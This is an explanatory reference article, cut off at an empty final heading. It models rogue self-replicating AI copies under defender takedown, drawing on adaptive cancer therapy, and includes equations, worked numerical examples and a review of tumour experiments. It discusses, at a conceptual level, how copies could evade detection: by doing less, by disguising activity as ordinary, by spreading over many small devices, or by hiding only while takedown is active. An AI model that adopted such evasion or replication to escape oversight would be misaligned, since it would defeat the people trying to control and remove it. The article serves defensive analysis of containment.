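# Whether evasive copies of a rogue AI pay costs that detectable copies can exploit

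## The question and the cancer treatment it comes from

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to copy itself, spread across computers and adapt to obstacles without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of hazards from advanced AI, treats it as a possible route to permanent loss of human control, since shutting down servers would no longer work as a safeguard. A rogue copy is an instance of an AI system that runs and can copy itself without permission from its developer or any host. A host is the machine or rented account on which the copy runs. Free-living rogue copies are still hypothetical, although AI agents have already broken into outside systems and out of the environments meant to contain them (Sourbut, 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*).

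Suppose rogue copies spread and defenders (AI companies, network operators, public agencies) try to remove them. Defenders can remove only the copies they find, so the copies that hide best survive and produce the next generation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that copies better at evading detection will outcompete and replace the rest.

Cancer doctors face a version of this problem, because drugs kill the sensitive cells and leave the resistant ones. In some cancers, though, resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones, and doctors have exploited this by leaving sensitive cells alive to compete with them. The question is whether hiding similarly handicaps rogue copies and, if so, whether defenders could exploit that. Nobody has measured this in a population of rogue copies. The evidence consists of controlled tests on AI systems, mathematical models, and analogies with cells,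 microbes and ordinary malware. The analogies deserve much less trust than measurements.

### How removal turns into selection

Natural selection has three standard conditions, none of which requires a living cell: individuals differ, later generations keep some of the differences, and some of the differences affect how widely an individual or its traits spread. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* applies these conditions to AI systems.

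A rogue copy would carry its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, write that prompts, memories, tools, program code and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model) can also persist from one AI agent to the next. Differences could arise when a system rewrites its code, when someone trains it further, or when someone merges two models. Rana and Singh list evasion, market performance and benchmark scores among the pressures that could then select among the resulting systems. To judge whether a system is dangerous, they ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

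A variant is a group of copies that share an inherited difference, such as how much they hide. Copies are detectable if defenders find them at a high rate, and evasive if defenders find them at a low rate. Takedown is the removal of copies by defenders, measured as the share of a variant they remove per day.

Selection is the change in a population's make-up when inherited variants survive or copy themselves at unequal rates. An invented example shows how fast it can happen, even when no copy learns or intends anything. Suppose there are 1,000 rogue copies, 990 detectable and 10 evasive, and each day takedown removes 90 per cent of the detectable copies and 10 per cent of the evasive ones. If no new copies are made, 99 detectable and 9 evasive copies remain after one day, about 10 and 8 after two, and about 1 and 7 after three. The defenders have then removed more than 99 per cent of the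 population, but seven of the eight remaining copies are evasive. If both variants also grew at the same rate, the totals would change but the proportions would not.

Takedown selects for evasion only if evasiveness is inherited, meaning that the offspring of hidden copies tend to be hidden too. If a copy survives only because it landed on a neglected machine, and its offspring land on ordinary ones, the next generation will be as easy to find as the last.

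Generations could also be short. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, an early statement of the evolutionary worry, Hendrycks (2023) pointed out that AI systems could copy and edit their own code, and imagined several generations passing within minutes. He was writing about AI development in general, and rogue copies on poor hardware might reproduce much more slowly.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish two settings in which AI systems could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody steers. Rogue copies under takedown belong to the ecosystem scenario, although the defenders supply much of the selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the three scientists' warning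 that attempts to control evolving AI, unless 100 per cent efficient, will favour the ability to get round the control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks that today's AI systems resemble domesticated animals and are nowhere near feral, but he accepts the warning for any that did go feral.

### What counts as evasion

Evasion is any inherited trait that lowers the share of a variant's copies that takedowns remove each day. This includes at least three rather different kinds of trait, and there is no reason to expect them all to put a variant at the same disadvantage.

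A copy can make itself harder to detect by doing less, because computing, communicating and earning money all leave traces that defenders could notice. But it then gets less done, and it has to copy itself less.

A copy can stay busy while concealing its activity as something ordinary. Its loss is then the extra work of concealment, which might be large or trivial.

Finally, a population can spread over many small hosts. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, consider this possibility for Anthropic, the AI company, where the hosts are cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Such a population would have no central point for defenders to shut off, but it might need days to double. Each device may be no harder to spot than a server, but defenders still remove copies at a lower rate because they have to deal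 with many small machines instead of a few large ones.

### From maximal dosing to adaptive therapy

Doctors give most cancer drugs at or near the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose a patient can take before the side-effects become unacceptable. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* (Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to experiments in the 1960s. Skipper, Schabel and Wilcox gave mice with leukaemia either a low dose every day or a single high dose. The single dose reduced the disease more and gave a better chance of cure, even though the daily schedule delivered more drug in total.

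The explanation was that most of the leukaemia cells were dividing and much alike, so a given dose killed the same fraction however many there were. A dose that kills 99.9 per cent takes a billion cells down to a million, and the next takes a million down to a thousand. Getting to zero therefore meant dosing as high and as often as the patient could bear. This reasoning is sound for a uniform population, and regimens built on it produced long remissions and some cures in childhood leukaemia. Results are poorer where the disease comes back. Among adults with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, according to Strobl and colleagues, more than 75 per cent show no evidence of disease after four to six weeks of initial chemotherapy, but only about 30 per cent are cured.

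Resistant cells account for much of the gap. Seyedi, Teo and colleagues (2024) describe how in *Testing Adaptive Therapy Protocols Using Gemcitabine and Capecitabine in a Preclinical Model*. Before treatment, the tumour consists mainly of sensitive cells, with a few resistant ones. A maximal dose quickly kills most of the sensitive cells, which frees space and nutrients for the resistant cells to multiply. When a suppressed type expands like this after its competitors have gone, it is called competitive release. The surviving cells can be very few at first, and *Adaptive cancer therapy* (2025) notes that clinical tests usually miss them.

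One popular illustration of competitive release is misleading because it confuses losing a predator with losing a rival. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a primer for clinicians, compares resistant cells with the elk of Yellowstone, whose numbers grew rapidly after people eliminated the wolves. But the cells that chemotherapy kills were competing with the resistant cells, not preying on them. The distinction matters for rogue copies because defenders act as predators, while detectable copies may be rivals of evasive ones. A defender who eases off therefore preserves any such rivals but also hunts less.

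In adaptive therapy, doctors reduce or pause cancer treatment to keep sensitive cells alive as competitors of resistant ones. The idea came from farming, where pest managers had learned to use the smallest effective dose of pesticide because sensitive insects can outcompete resistant ones when there is little or no pesticide. *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) describes how doctors treat until the tumour has shrunk, then stop until it has regrown. During the pause, sensitive cells grow back and occupy space that resistant cells would otherwise take. A small pilot trial in prostate cancer had promising results with a simple rule of this kind, based on prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the amount of tumour. Doctors stopped the drug when the antigen level had fallen to half its starting value and resumed when it had returned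 to its starting value.

The treatment aims to control tumours that doctors are unlikely to cure, and its drawback is that the patient carries a larger tumour in the meantime. It also assumes that resistant cells already exist and that maximal dosing cannot eliminate them, which Wu and colleagues put first among their conditions. Without that assumption, there is a case for treating aggressively instead. In the 1980s Goldie and Coldman showed with a mathematical model that the chance of a resistance mutation rises steeply as a tumour grows, and they concluded that doctors should treat early and aggressively. Strobl and colleagues find the clinical evidence for that advice limited. The same reasoning still applies to rogue AI, because defenders who could remove every rogue copy before an evasive variant appeared would have no reason to hold back.

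Whatever terms are used, the two problems also differ in that a resistant cell is hard to kill and an evasive copy is hard to find. The doctor in the prostate trial could track the whole tumour with a blood test, and Wu and colleagues say that adaptive therapy remains largely confined to cancers where such monitoring is reliable. Defenders' count of a rogue AI's copies would, by definition, omit the evasive ones, which are the most important to manage.

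### Slow growth and crowding

Descriptions of adaptive therapy often conflate a difference in growth rate with a shortage of space, though a tumour can have either without the other. The breast-cancer primer, for instance, describes resistant cells as "suppressed by faster-growing sensitive cells", which combines the two.

The difference in speed is the cost of resistance, meaning the growth that a resistant cell or microbe loses, compared with a sensitive one, when no drug is present. *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols* expresses it as a longer doubling time, and cites laboratory cultures in which sensitive cells outcompeted their drug-resistant relatives within a few generations without the drug. The cost can arise in different ways. Strobl and colleagues list molecular pumps and dormancy among the mechanisms of resistance. A cell that pumps the drug out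 keeps dividing but spends energy on the pumps, rather like a rogue copy that works at concealment. A dormant cell escapes drugs that attack dividing cells but does not divide, which is closer to a copy that does less. These analogies don't show how large the cost of hiding would be for an AI system.

Competition between cells is separate from any disadvantage that resistance itself carries. Wu and colleagues require that sensitive and resistant cells compete for limited space and resources, and add that resistance "ideally" also puts cells at a disadvantage. *Beyond Darwin* similarly says that treatment breaks need competition that doctors can exploit, and that the benefit is greatest when resistance carries some disadvantage.

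Another example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a tumour with ample room starts with 100 sensitive cells, which double every 10 days, and 100 resistant cells, which double every 12.5 days because resistance has a growth cost of 20 per cent. After 50 days there are 3,200 sensitive and 1,600 resistant cells, so the resistant share has fallen from a half to a third. But there would still be 1,600 resistant cells if the doctor had killed every sensitive cell on the first day. If the two types don't compete, the cost slows the resistant cells but gives the doctor no reason to spare the sensitive ones.

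Even if resistance has no cost, sparing sensitive cells holds resistant cells down when the sensitive cells fill nearly all of the tumour, because they leave the resistant cells little room to grow. This effect weakens with repeated treatment. Each course of the drug kills mainly sensitive cells, and both types recover at the same rate in the break that follows, so the sensitive cells never regain the share they lost. If resistance also has a cost, they regain some of it during the breaks.

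The same distinction applies to rogue copies. Evasion cost, written *c*, is the fraction of its copying rate that a variant loses by hiding. An evasive variant that makes eight copies in the time a detectable one makes ten has a *c* of 0.2. Copies would compete only if machines or money were scarce enough that one copy's gain was another's loss. If *c* were high but vulnerable machines remained plentiful, evasive copies would spread more slowly, which would help defenders, but defenders would still gain nothing by leaving a detectable copy in place.

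Wu and colleagues also require that the drug not push sensitive cells into a temporary drug-tolerant state or, if it does, that the cells become sensitive again quickly during the breaks. Rogue copies might fail this condition more easily than cells do, because a copy able to change its own behaviour could start hiding when takedown begins and stop when it eases. It would then bear the disadvantages of hiding only while hiding is useful.

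There are three answers to whether defenders could turn hiding against the copies that hide. One is that hiding puts copies at a large enough disadvantage to exploit, so detectable copies could help defenders as sensitive cells help the doctor. Another is that hiding brings almost no disadvantage, so any takedown short of complete removal only selects for evasive copies. The last is that no population of rogue copies is evolving yet. Even *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) grants that the self-copying seen in tests of AI systems is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

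## A model of detectable and evasive copies under takedown

Rogue copies persist only if new working copies come online faster than existing ones are shut down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this condition for an AI system that earns money, rents computers with it and starts more copies of itself there. The system must also break even before it can pay for copies, which means its expected income has to cover the cost of running the model and of tools, servers, transactions and failed attempts.

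The race condition uses one copying rate and one takedown rate for the whole lineage. If defenders catch some copies and miss others, the lineage can lose the race on average while its evasive variant still copies itself faster than it is taken down. Cadotte (2026) points out in *Evolutionary AI Control* that selection can push a population's average rate of unauthorised copying past a safety limit even though no agent's own rate has changed. Cadotte also shows that a lineage that loses the race can survive if an outside source keeps supplying new copies. The race condition also leaves out crowding, which adaptive therapy depends on. A model with two variants and a limited number of hosts can include both crowding and the difference in takedown rates.

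### The terms of the model

The model below is an illustration made for this reference. Its form comes from research on tumours, and nobody has fitted it to a population of AI copies. Let *D* be the number of detectable copies, *E* the number of evasive copies, and *N* = *D* + *E* the total. Their rates of change are:

d*D*/d*t* = *D* [ *r*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *m* − *d*₁ ]

d*E*/d*t* = *E* [ (1 − *c*)*r*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *m* − *d*₂ ]

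Each bracket gives the growth per copy per day, and its first term is copying. A detectable copy with unlimited room makes *r* new copies a day. The capacity, *K*, is the number of copies that the available machines and money could support if none ever disappeared, and 1 − *N*/*K* is the fraction of that capacity still free. The copying rate falls in a straight line as the population *N* grows, and reaches zero when *N* equals *K*. This is logistic growth, the simplest standard model of a population with limited room. Evasive copies do everything more slowly by the fraction *c*, the evasion cost.

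The remaining terms are loss rates. Turnover, *m*, is the rate of losses that defenders did not cause, such as when an owner wipes a machine or a rental lapses. Defenders take down detectable copies at the rate *d*₁ and evasive copies at the lower rate *d*₂. A rate of 0.05 a day means that roughly 5 per cent of the copies are lost each day.

*Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy* (Strobl, West and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same equations as the model above, but for drug-sensitive and resistant cells. Its drug kills only dividing cells, so it is less effective in a crowded tumour, where few cells divide. In the model above, takedown removes copies at the same rate whatever they are doing. That seems the more natural starting point for software, though it would be wrong if defenders mainly caught copies while they were replicating.

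The equations also assume that every copy takes up the same amount of room and that both variants have the same turnover, but neither assumption is necessary. *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy* (2025) gives sensitive and resistant cells separate death rates and lets each type crowd the other to a different degree. The assumption that no copy ever changes variant is more doubtful. *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty* (2026) treats conversion between cell types as negligible during treatment, which is easier to defend for cells than for software that can alter its own behaviour.

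Finally, logistic growth makes growth per copy fastest when copies are few. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes instead that collaborating agents must pass a population threshold before their numbers grow rapidly. If rogue copies needed one another's help like this, a takedown that pushed them below the threshold could eliminate them, and removing detectable copies might hurt evasive ones by depriving them of partners. The model would then overestimate how much evasive copies gain when detectable ones are removed.

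### When takedown favours evasion

Subtracting the first bracket from the second gives the daily growth rate of the ratio of evasive to detectable copies, *E*/*D*:

(*d*₁ − *d*₂) − *c r*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Turnover removes both variants at the same rate, so it cancels out. Evasive copies gain share whenever the reduction in takedown rate from hiding, *d*₁ − *d*₂, is larger than the reduction in copying rate.

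While the copies have plenty of room to grow, *N*/*K* is close to zero, so evasive copies gain share when *c r* is less than *d*₁ − *d*₂.

The second threshold applies at saturation. A population of almost entirely detectable copies stops growing when copying just replaces losses, or *r*(1 − *N*/*K*) = *m* + *d*₁. Substituting this into the expression above gives (*d*₁ − *d*₂) − *c*(*m* + *d*₁), so a few evasive copies can spread through the saturated population when *c* is smaller than (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/(*m* + *d*₁).

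An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the thresholds can be. Suppose detectable copies would double every 10 days with unlimited room and no losses, so *r* is 0.0693 a day. Turnover is 0.02 a day and the evasion cost is 0.2. Light takedown removes detectable copies at 0.01 a day and evasive ones at 0.001. Strong takedown removes both at five times those rates. The table gives each variant's daily growth rate when room is plentiful, and the share of capacity it would eventually fill without the other variant.

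| Takedown | Growth, detectable | Growth, evasive | Capacity filled, detectable | Capacity filled, evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.5% | 71% | 64% |
| Light | 3.9% | 3.4% | 57% | 62% |
| Strong | −0.1% | 3.0% | 0% | 55% |

Under strong takedown, evasive copies win in any conditions because detectable copies can't replace themselves. Under light takedown, the result depends on whether the population has room to grow. When it does, detectable copies spread faster, at 3.9 per cent a day against 3.4, because hiding reduces copying by 0.0139 a day and removals by only 0.009. Once the population is full, evasive copies have the advantage if the evasion cost *c* is below 0.009/0.03, or 0.30, so they win at the evasion cost of 0.2 used here.

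Evasion cuts a copy's rate of copying by a fifth, which is a smaller loss in a full population because copying is slower there. A detectable copy under light takedown then makes only 0.03 new copies a day, enough to replace losses. Evasion would reduce that by 0.006 a day, less than the 0.009 losses a day that hiding prevents. The capacity columns show the same result. Detectable copies stop growing when the population reaches 57 per cent of capacity, while evasive copies can keep growing until it reaches 62 per cent. Evasive copies therefore gradually replace detectable ones, with the ratio of evasive to detectable copies taking about 231 days to double.

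Under light takedown, an evasion cost below 0.13 favours evasive copies at any stage, and one above 0.30 favours detectable copies at any stage. Between those values, the result depends on how crowded the hosts are. Measurements are needed to determine whether real evasion costs are near this range.

The model so far assumes that hiding slows copying by a fixed percentage. If hiding instead caused a flat daily loss, for example because some copies failed to pay a fee and shut down, the loss would not shrink as hosts filled up. The two thresholds would then become one, and evasive copies would gain whenever the flat loss was smaller than *d*₁ − *d*₂. Viossat and Noble (2021), in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, draw similar distinctions for resistant cells, which may grow more slowly, cope worse with crowding of any kind, or suffer particularly from crowding by sensitive cells.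 In their idealised case, halving the resistant cells' growth rate doubles the time to progression under both containment and aggressive treatment, so it does not change containment's relative advantage. Both kinds of weakness under crowding increase that advantage. Defenders therefore need to know how hiding puts copies at a disadvantage, as well as the size of *c*.

### Release after a strong takedown

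Suppose detectable copies have filled the hosts before anyone acts. The population stands at 71 per cent of capacity, with one evasive copy for every hundred detectable ones. Defenders then start the strong takedown and sustain it.

At first both variants shrink. Detectable copies decline by 5 per cent a day, and evasive ones by 0.9 per cent because the hosts are still too crowded for them to replace their losses. After about six days the population has dropped below 55 per cent of capacity and the evasive copies begin to increase. The total keeps falling for about 110 days, to 14 per cent of capacity, and then rises. By day 134 half the copies are evasive, and in the end evasive copies alone fill 55 per cent of capacity.

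This is competitive release in the strict sense, since the number of evasive copies was falling until takedown removed their competitors. Defenders could easily miss it, because evasive copies multiply for more than a hundred days while the total number of copies falls. Defenders who could count only detectable copies would never see the total rise again.

The takedown still reduced occupied capacity from 71 to 55 per cent. With an evasion cost of zero, it would have reduced it only to 64 per cent. But defenders now remove the surviving copies at 0.5 per cent a day, compared with nearly 5 per cent for the original population. At this intensity, they would eliminate the evasive variant only if its evasion cost exceeded 0.64. Otherwise they would have to find evasive copies about seven times as fast, raising *d*₂ from 0.005 to more than 0.035 a day.

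The race condition does not predict these outcomes if defenders apply it to the average copy. In a population with room to grow and 99 detectable copies for every evasive one, strong takedown removes the average copy slightly faster than it replicates, so the lineage appears to be dying out. Meanwhile, the number of evasive copies grows by 3 per cent a day, doubling about every 23 days. Defenders have to apply the condition that Qu and colleagues give to each variant separately, because a lineage persists if any of its variants satisfies it.

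The equations treat *E* as a continuous quantity that can grow from any starting value, however small. But if only two or three evasive copies exist, a few chance shutdowns could eliminate the variant before release begins.

### How slowly a pause reverses selection

Setting both takedown rates to zero is the equivalent of a break in treatment. The ratio of evasive to detectable copies then falls at a rate of *c r*(1 − *N*/*K*) per day.

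When copies have room to grow, the ratio of evasive to detectable copies falls at a rate of 0.0139 a day, so it halves in 50 days. This halving time is the 10-day doubling time divided by the evasion cost *c*, so it would be 200 days if *c* were 0.05. Under strong takedown, the ratio instead doubles in 22 days when there is room to grow.

The evasive copies also keep multiplying during the pause. In the 50 days it takes to halve their ratio to detectable copies, their number grows nearly sixfold. Viossat and Noble identify the same problem in cancer. Advocates of adaptive therapy have hoped that, if resistance puts cells at a large enough disadvantage, each cycle of treatment and pause might leave the tumour's make-up almost unchanged, so that doctors could repeat the cycle indefinitely. Viossat and Noble point out that if the number of resistant cells rises during treatment, that number,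 and not just their frequency, would have to fall during the pause. Earlier mathematical models typically do not meet this condition.

In the model, a pause reduces the number of evasive copies if more than 64 per cent of host capacity is occupied, and lets it grow if less is. When detectable copies fill 71 per cent of capacity, each evasive copy makes 0.016 new copies a day and turnover removes 0.02, so the number of evasive copies shrinks by 0.4 per cent a day. Defenders would have to leave the hosts that full for 173 days to halve the number of evasive copies.

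At saturation, the ratio falls at *c* × *m* a day, so the speed of the decline depends on turnover. If copies never disappeared on their own, a full population would do no copying, and a variant that copies more slowly would lose nothing. Strobl and colleagues found the equivalent in tumours. Without turnover, an untreated tumour keeps its slower-growing resistant cells indefinitely, but with turnover those cells eventually die out. According to a University of Oxford account of the study, the researchers were puzzled that the cost of resistance at first seemed to make little difference to the benefit of adaptive therapy, a result explained by their having left out cell death.

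Other simulations gave broadly similar results. *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition*, which simulates cells in space, found that a cost of resistance slows the tumour under both standard and adaptive treatment but adds little to competition unless cells also turn over. In the two-drug simulations of *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols*, treatments that adjusted the dose worked better when the cost of resistance was higher and when cells turned over faster.

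Evidence from patients is less direct. Strobl and colleagues fitted their equations to the records of 67 men who had received intermittent treatment for prostate cancer, and discarded 15 for whom the fit was poor. Neither the cost nor turnover alone distinguished the men who relapsed from those who did not, but their sum was lower in those who relapsed. Nobody had measured either quantity in these men. Both were estimated by fitting the equations to a blood test, so the result supports the theory without confirming it.

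Higher turnover would also make pauses less necessary. If *m* in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.02, a pause at saturation would halve the ratio in 69 days. But evasive copies would then grow by less than 0.1 per cent a day under strong takedown alone, and slightly stronger takedown would eliminate them. Strobl and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their model of tumours, where those that respond best to adaptive therapy are the ones that continuous treatment only just fails to cure. This made them somewhat sceptical of the longest predicted gains.

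### Containment without a cost

If hiding has no cost, *c* is zero and the ratio of evasive to detectable copies grows at rate *d*₁ − *d*₂, regardless of the state of the hosts. Any takedown that spares evasive copies then favours them, even if it removes detectable copies slowly.

Crowding still limits the number of evasive copies even if hiding puts them at no disadvantage. In the example, when detectable copies fill 71 per cent of capacity and there is no takedown, such evasive copies only replace themselves. If defenders used the strong takedown to clear away the detectable copies, the evasive ones would grow by 4.4 per cent a day, doubling about every 16 days. Leaving detectable copies in place could therefore hold evasive ones back.

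Viossat and Noble proved a general version of this for tumours. Doctors can slow fully resistant cells only through competition from sensitive ones, which is strongest when they keep as many sensitive cells as the patient can tolerate. If extra sensitive cells never speed up the growth of resistant ones, a tumour takes longest to exceed a given size when doctors hold it at exactly that size until no sensitive cells remain. Among treatments that eventually eliminate the sensitive cells, killing them all at the start is the worst. The proof does not require resistance to reduce a cell's fitness, and resistant cells may even be fitter than sensitive ones.

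Viossat and Noble use Gompertzian growth, in which a tumour's growth slows markedly long before it nears capacity, to illustrate how much time containment gains. For a tumour of 10 billion cells, of which 230,000 are resistant, ideal containment keeps the tumour from exceeding its starting size for 340 days, compared with 186 days if every sensitive cell is killed instantly. With a realistic limit on the dose, containment does this for 318 days and maximal dosing for 236.

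Those gains depend heavily on the growth curve. The tumour in the example occupies only half a per cent of its capacity of 2 trillion cells. Under Gompertzian growth, removing the sensitive cells still makes the resistant ones grow about three times as fast at first. Under logistic growth, which the model of copies uses, removing the sensitive cells would speed up the resistant ones by about half a per cent, because crowding barely slows a population that small. Viossat and Noble warn that logistic growth predicts smaller gains, possibly much smaller. No one knows which curve would describe rogue copies, and the choice matters as much as the value of *c*.

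Strobl and colleagues did use logistic growth, and they still found gains from adaptive therapy without a fitness cost of resistance, provided that resistant cells were rare and the tumour was close to its maximum size. Adaptive therapy delayed progression by 3 to 104 days when 1 per cent of cells were resistant at the start, and by 19 to 211 days when 0.1 per cent were, depending on how close the tumour was to its maximum size. At 10 per cent there was no gain, because the drug could not shrink the tumour enough to trigger a first pause in treatment. The review *Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment* describes different models' results as contrasting, and cites a colorectal cancer model in which the benefit was negligible unless sensitive and resistant cells differed substantially in fitness.

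Crowding brings evasive rogue copies close to a standstill only near saturation. Suppose defenders adjusted takedown to hold the detectable population at 30 per cent of capacity, while still removing evasive copies a tenth as fast as detectable ones. Evasive copies with no handicap from evasion would double every 27 days, compared with every 16 days once the strong takedown had cleared the hosts. Their growth would be slower but still exponential at first, and defenders would be tolerating a large rogue population to slow it.

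The theorem also assumes that treatment has no effect on resistant cells, whereas takedown in the example removes some evasive copies. Viossat and Noble say that when resistance is only partial, doctors can attack resistant cells with the drug as well as through competition. In that case, switching to the maximum dose before the low dose has failed may work better than containment alone.

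## The case that evasion is costly enough to exploit

In the model, the outcome of a takedown depends heavily on the evasion cost, *c*. The main reason to expect a substantial *c* comes from cancer research, where the developers of adaptive therapy argued that resistance nearly always slows a cell down. No one seems to have published the same argument about rogue AI, so applying it there is an inference from biology.

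### Why resistance should slow a cell down

A cell has limited energy and materials, and whatever it uses to survive a drug it can't use to divide. Enriquez-Navas, Kam and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting evolutionary principles to prolong tumor control in preclinical models*, give the example of cells that pump drugs out through their outer membrane. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells, and can use up to a third of all the ATP a cell makes. They help the cell survive when the drug is present, but without the drug they waste energy, and where nutrients are scarce, drug-sensitive neighbours outgrow the cells that have pumps.

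Adaptive therapy for cancer was designed around the reduced fitness of resistant cells. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* quotes an early statement of the therapy's aim, which describes these cells as "less fit but chemoresistant".

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, expect the cost of resistance to vary with its mechanism but seldom to be zero. They compare resistant cells with cavefish, which lost their eyes because eyes take resources to grow and maintain and are useless in the dark. Where nobody can measure the cost directly, they infer that sensitive cells are fitter without the drug if those cells make up most of a tumour before treatment. But resistant cells could also be rare because they arose recently, even if they grow as fast as the rest.

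Other specialists are more guarded. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* says the principle holds "often, but not universally", and notes that some mutations in the genes ESR1 and PIK3 may make breast cancer cells resistant at minimal cost. It also treats competitive release in metastatic breast cancer as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Sensitive and resistant cells in the same dish

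The most direct test is to grow sensitive and resistant cells together without the drug and see which takes over. *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols* cites cultures in which drug-sensitive MCF7 cells, a widely used line of human breast cancer cells, outcompeted MCF7Dox cells within a few generations. MCF7Dox is a related line that resists the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin.

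Enriquez-Navas and colleagues add that the resistant line reverts to the sensitive type unless doxorubicin stays in the dish, which they take as evidence that resistance has a cost. It is less clear whether sensitive cells replaced the resistant ones or the resistant cells made fewer pumps, since the same researchers think most resistance comes from cells making more of the machinery their genes already encode.

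Another laboratory found no cost in a similar pair of cell lines. For *Consequences of cell-to-cell P-glycoprotein transfer on acquired multidrug resistance in breast cancer* (2011), Pasquier, Magal and colleagues counted cells every 12 hours for five and a half days. Without doxorubicin, the sensitive cells doubled every 26.8 hours and the resistant ones every 26.3. Doses that shrank the sensitive population barely affected the resistant one, so the resistance was real.

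Resistance may be a disadvantage only when nutrients are scarce. In *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025) grew ovarian cancer cells alongside descendants that had become resistant to the drug cisplatin. In a standard medium containing 10 per cent serum, which supplies nutrients and growth factors, the resistant cells increased their share whatever the starting mixture, and the two types showed no sign of competing. When the researchers cut the serum to 0.5 per cent, the sensitive cells grew faster than the resistant ones by 0.08 doublings a day. At that rate, the ratio of sensitive to resistant cells doubles every twelve and a half days. The sensitive cells also slowed the growth of the resistant cells and caused more of them to die, while the resistant cells had no such effect on the sensitive ones.

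The result varied between pairs. Two other resistant lines from the same parent also did worse alongside sensitive cells when serum was scarce. In a pair from a different parent line, the sensitive and resistant cells grew about equally well, and whichever type was rarer suffered more from competition. Hockings and colleagues also injected mice with mixtures of the original pair, without giving them any drug. After 12 weeks, sensitive cells made up a larger share of every mixed tumour than of the injected mixture, so at least for these cells, the cost also appeared in live animals.

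Other experiments also suggest that resistance can put cells at a disadvantage. In *E2F1 mediates competition, proliferation and response to cisplatin*, sensitive ovarian cancer cells outnumbered resistant ones within a week in a culture that began with two resistant cells for every sensitive one. Cleveland Clinic's *Evolutionary games have high stakes in treatment resistant cancer* reports that sensitive lung cancer cells displace resistant ones unless the drug gefitinib is present, which reverses the outcome.

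### Adaptive treatment in mice

A cost that appears in cell culture may still be too small or too slow to be useful in treatment. Enriquez-Navas and colleagues tested adaptive schedules of the drug paclitaxel on mice with human breast tumours. One group received a standard course of high doses for two and a half weeks. A second received doses that the researchers adjusted according to tumour size, and a third received full doses but skipped them whenever the tumour was stable or shrinking.

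The researchers treated tumours larger than 1,000 cubic millimetres as lethal. In the more aggressive of the two cancers they tested, half the untreated mice had tumours that large after 75.5 days. The standard course delayed this to 108.5 days, and skipping doses delayed it to 109. With adjusted doses, only 2 of 12 mice developed tumours that large during the 155 days of the trials.

This large difference is hard to attribute to the cost of resistance. Mice on adjusted doses received more drug in total than those on the standard course, over a longer period. Skipping doses gave sensitive cells complete breaks from the drug, when the cost of resistance should help them most, yet it did no better than standard treatment. The tumours on adjusted doses also had a better blood supply and less dead tissue, which the researchers suggest may have helped low doses keep working.

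*Testing Adaptive Therapy Protocols Using Gemcitabine and Capecitabine in a Preclinical Model* compared more schedules in 70 mice, with six in each treated group and four left untreated. The researchers first made MCF7 cells resistant to fulvestrant and palbociclib, two common breast cancer drugs. In a dish, the resistant cells doubled every 48 hours and the original cells every 41, so resistance had slowed growth by about 15 per cent. The researchers then implanted the resistant cells in the mice and treated the tumours with two other drugs, gemcitabine and capecitabine.

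They reported hazard ratios, which compare the risk of dying at any given moment in two groups. With capecitabine alone, adjusting the dose gave a hazard ratio of 0.22 compared with maximal dosing, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.043 to 1.1, so the data are compatible with no benefit. Results were clearer when the researchers alternated the two drugs. Compared with maximal doses of both drugs together, alternating them gave a hazard ratio of 0.11 (0.024 to 0.55) with adjusted doses and 0.07 (0.013 to 0.42) when treatment stopped and restarted according to tumour size.

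Those comparisons changed both the dose and the way the drugs were combined, so they can't isolate the effect of sparing sensitive cells. The 15 per cent slowdown doesn't explain them either. It came from resistance to fulvestrant and palbociclib, and every implanted cell came from the resistant line, so that line never competed with its faster-growing parent in the mice. The experiment supports adaptive dosing but doesn't show how much of a disadvantage resistance to gemcitabine or capecitabine is to a cell.

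Hockings and colleagues came closer to linking the two by testing adaptive doses of carboplatin on tumours grown from cells like those they had studied in competition. Four of the five mice given adaptive doses for sensitive tumours survived the 20-week experiment without tumour growth, whereas all the mice on standard treatment died or had to be killed early. But each standard group had only two mice, and the adaptive groups again received more drug in total, though not more per day. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether evolution or the larger total dose had prolonged survival.

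Even a real cost might be too small to matter. Some models found gains without any cost, but in the simulations in *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols*, adaptive therapy beat standard treatment only when the cost was relatively large. Cells resistant to both drugs divided at a third of the rate of fully sensitive cells by default, and at half the rate in the milder case. Both slowdowns are far larger than the 15 per cent slowdown in the MCF7 cells.

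### The abiraterone trial

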